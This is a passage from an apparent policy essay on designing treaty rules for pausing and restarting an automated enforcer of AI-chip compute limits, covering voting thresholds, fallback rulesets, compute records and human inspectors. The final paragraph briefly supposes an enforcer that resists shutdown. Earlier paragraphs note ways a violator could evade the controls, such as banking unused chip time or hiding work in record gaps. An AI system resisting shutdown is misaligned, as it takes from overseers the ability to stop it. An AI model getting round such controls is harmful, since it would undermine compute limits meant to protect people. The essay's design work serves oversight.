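The chip would need a trustworthy clock to do this, because the pause should end at a fixed date and time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers timing a chip's operating licence by counting its processing cycles, but an owner could then save up the remaining time by leaving the chip unused. If the pause were timed this way, a violator could switch its chips off during the pause and use the 72 unenforced hours months later, when nobody was watching for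 a breach.

With automatic restart, the enforcer may resume after the 72 hours with the fault still present. That risk is tolerable when only four parties have reported a problem and the others have had three days to consider it. Automatic restart is harder to defend after eight parties have extended the pause. The treaty could then allow a restart only if the repaired enforcer has passed an agreed set of test cases and eight parties vote for it.

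Eight parties could then keep the enforcer off indefinitely, either by refusing a restart or by repeatedly extending the pause for 30 days, without the ten signatures that removal requires. The higher threshold would protect only against steps that are hard to reverse, such as destroying the enforcer's keys or removing its hardware. To make ten the real threshold for ending enforcement, negotiators have to limit the number of extensions and let the enforcer restart after the last one, even if nine parties still believe it is faulty.

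Extensions can become routine without any such plan. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has repeatedly renewed since 1948. Some other legal provisions may depend on it, which would give lawmakers a reason to keep renewing it. Parties that started large AI projects during a long pause would have a similar reason to extend the pause. The treaty could discourage this by keeping the main limits in force through other means while the enforcer was off.

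### What stays in force during a pause

The chips could fall back on the baseline ruleset mentioned earlier. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, as long as the group's connections to other chips were too slow for it to join a larger group. It could also allow specific programs that the authorities had approved in advance, including common scientific simulations. If State A's climate simulation had been approved, its data centre could run it during the pause but could not start a large training run.

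A hostile bloc would gain little from a pause that left these limits in place. It could still interrupt other states' research for three days, which would benefit a state that had secretly escaped the controls. But most violators would face the same restrictions as everyone else.

The baseline would have to be right from the start. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if a permanent fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix the flaw without the users' cooperation. Permanently approving programs is also risky, because people may discover dangerous uses only later. If each state could approve its own programs, a violator could approve a forbidden training run.

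The chips could instead stop blocking computations but keep recording them. Petrie and colleagues describe records that account for all the computing a data centre could have done, so any gap would suggest hidden work. The other parties could examine these records after the pause and punish any breach, without leaving a faulty enforcer in charge of State A's data centre in the meantime. This would not deter a violator that expected to gain more in three days than it could later lose, and it would fail if the fault also affected the records.

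Human inspectors would provide a separate check. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list regular inspections of data centres and continuous monitoring by inspectors or tamper-resistant cameras. They see no technological obstacle to either, but say that controls built into chips are far from ready. Inspectors could watch for people moving chips or opening their protective cases, and could read the power meters. The inspectors would need to be in place before the pause, because a state could otherwise spend most of the 72 hours arguing about visas and access.

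The treaty also has to specify what happens to existing penalties during a pause. If State A's sanction continues, State A gets no relief even if it is innocent. Cancelling the sanction would let a guilty State A escape punishment with the help of four allies. Suspending it is a compromise that would let the bloc delay the punishment but not shorten it. A 90-day sanction would stop for three days and end three days later than planned, and the baseline limits would apply to the data centre during those three days.

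These safeguards are less suitable if an intruder controls the enforcer or the enforcer is resisting shutdown, because any part left running might be under the same control. The parties might then need to cut all power to the enforcer, including its records and perhaps its chips. Four parties should not be able to order such a broad shutdown on slight evidence, so the treaty could let four block new penalties and suspend disputed ones, but require eight to switch everything off. In the Saturday emergency, the four could stop the intruder from disabling more hospital data centres while they sought four more signatures, provided the intruder could not reach the pause mechanism.
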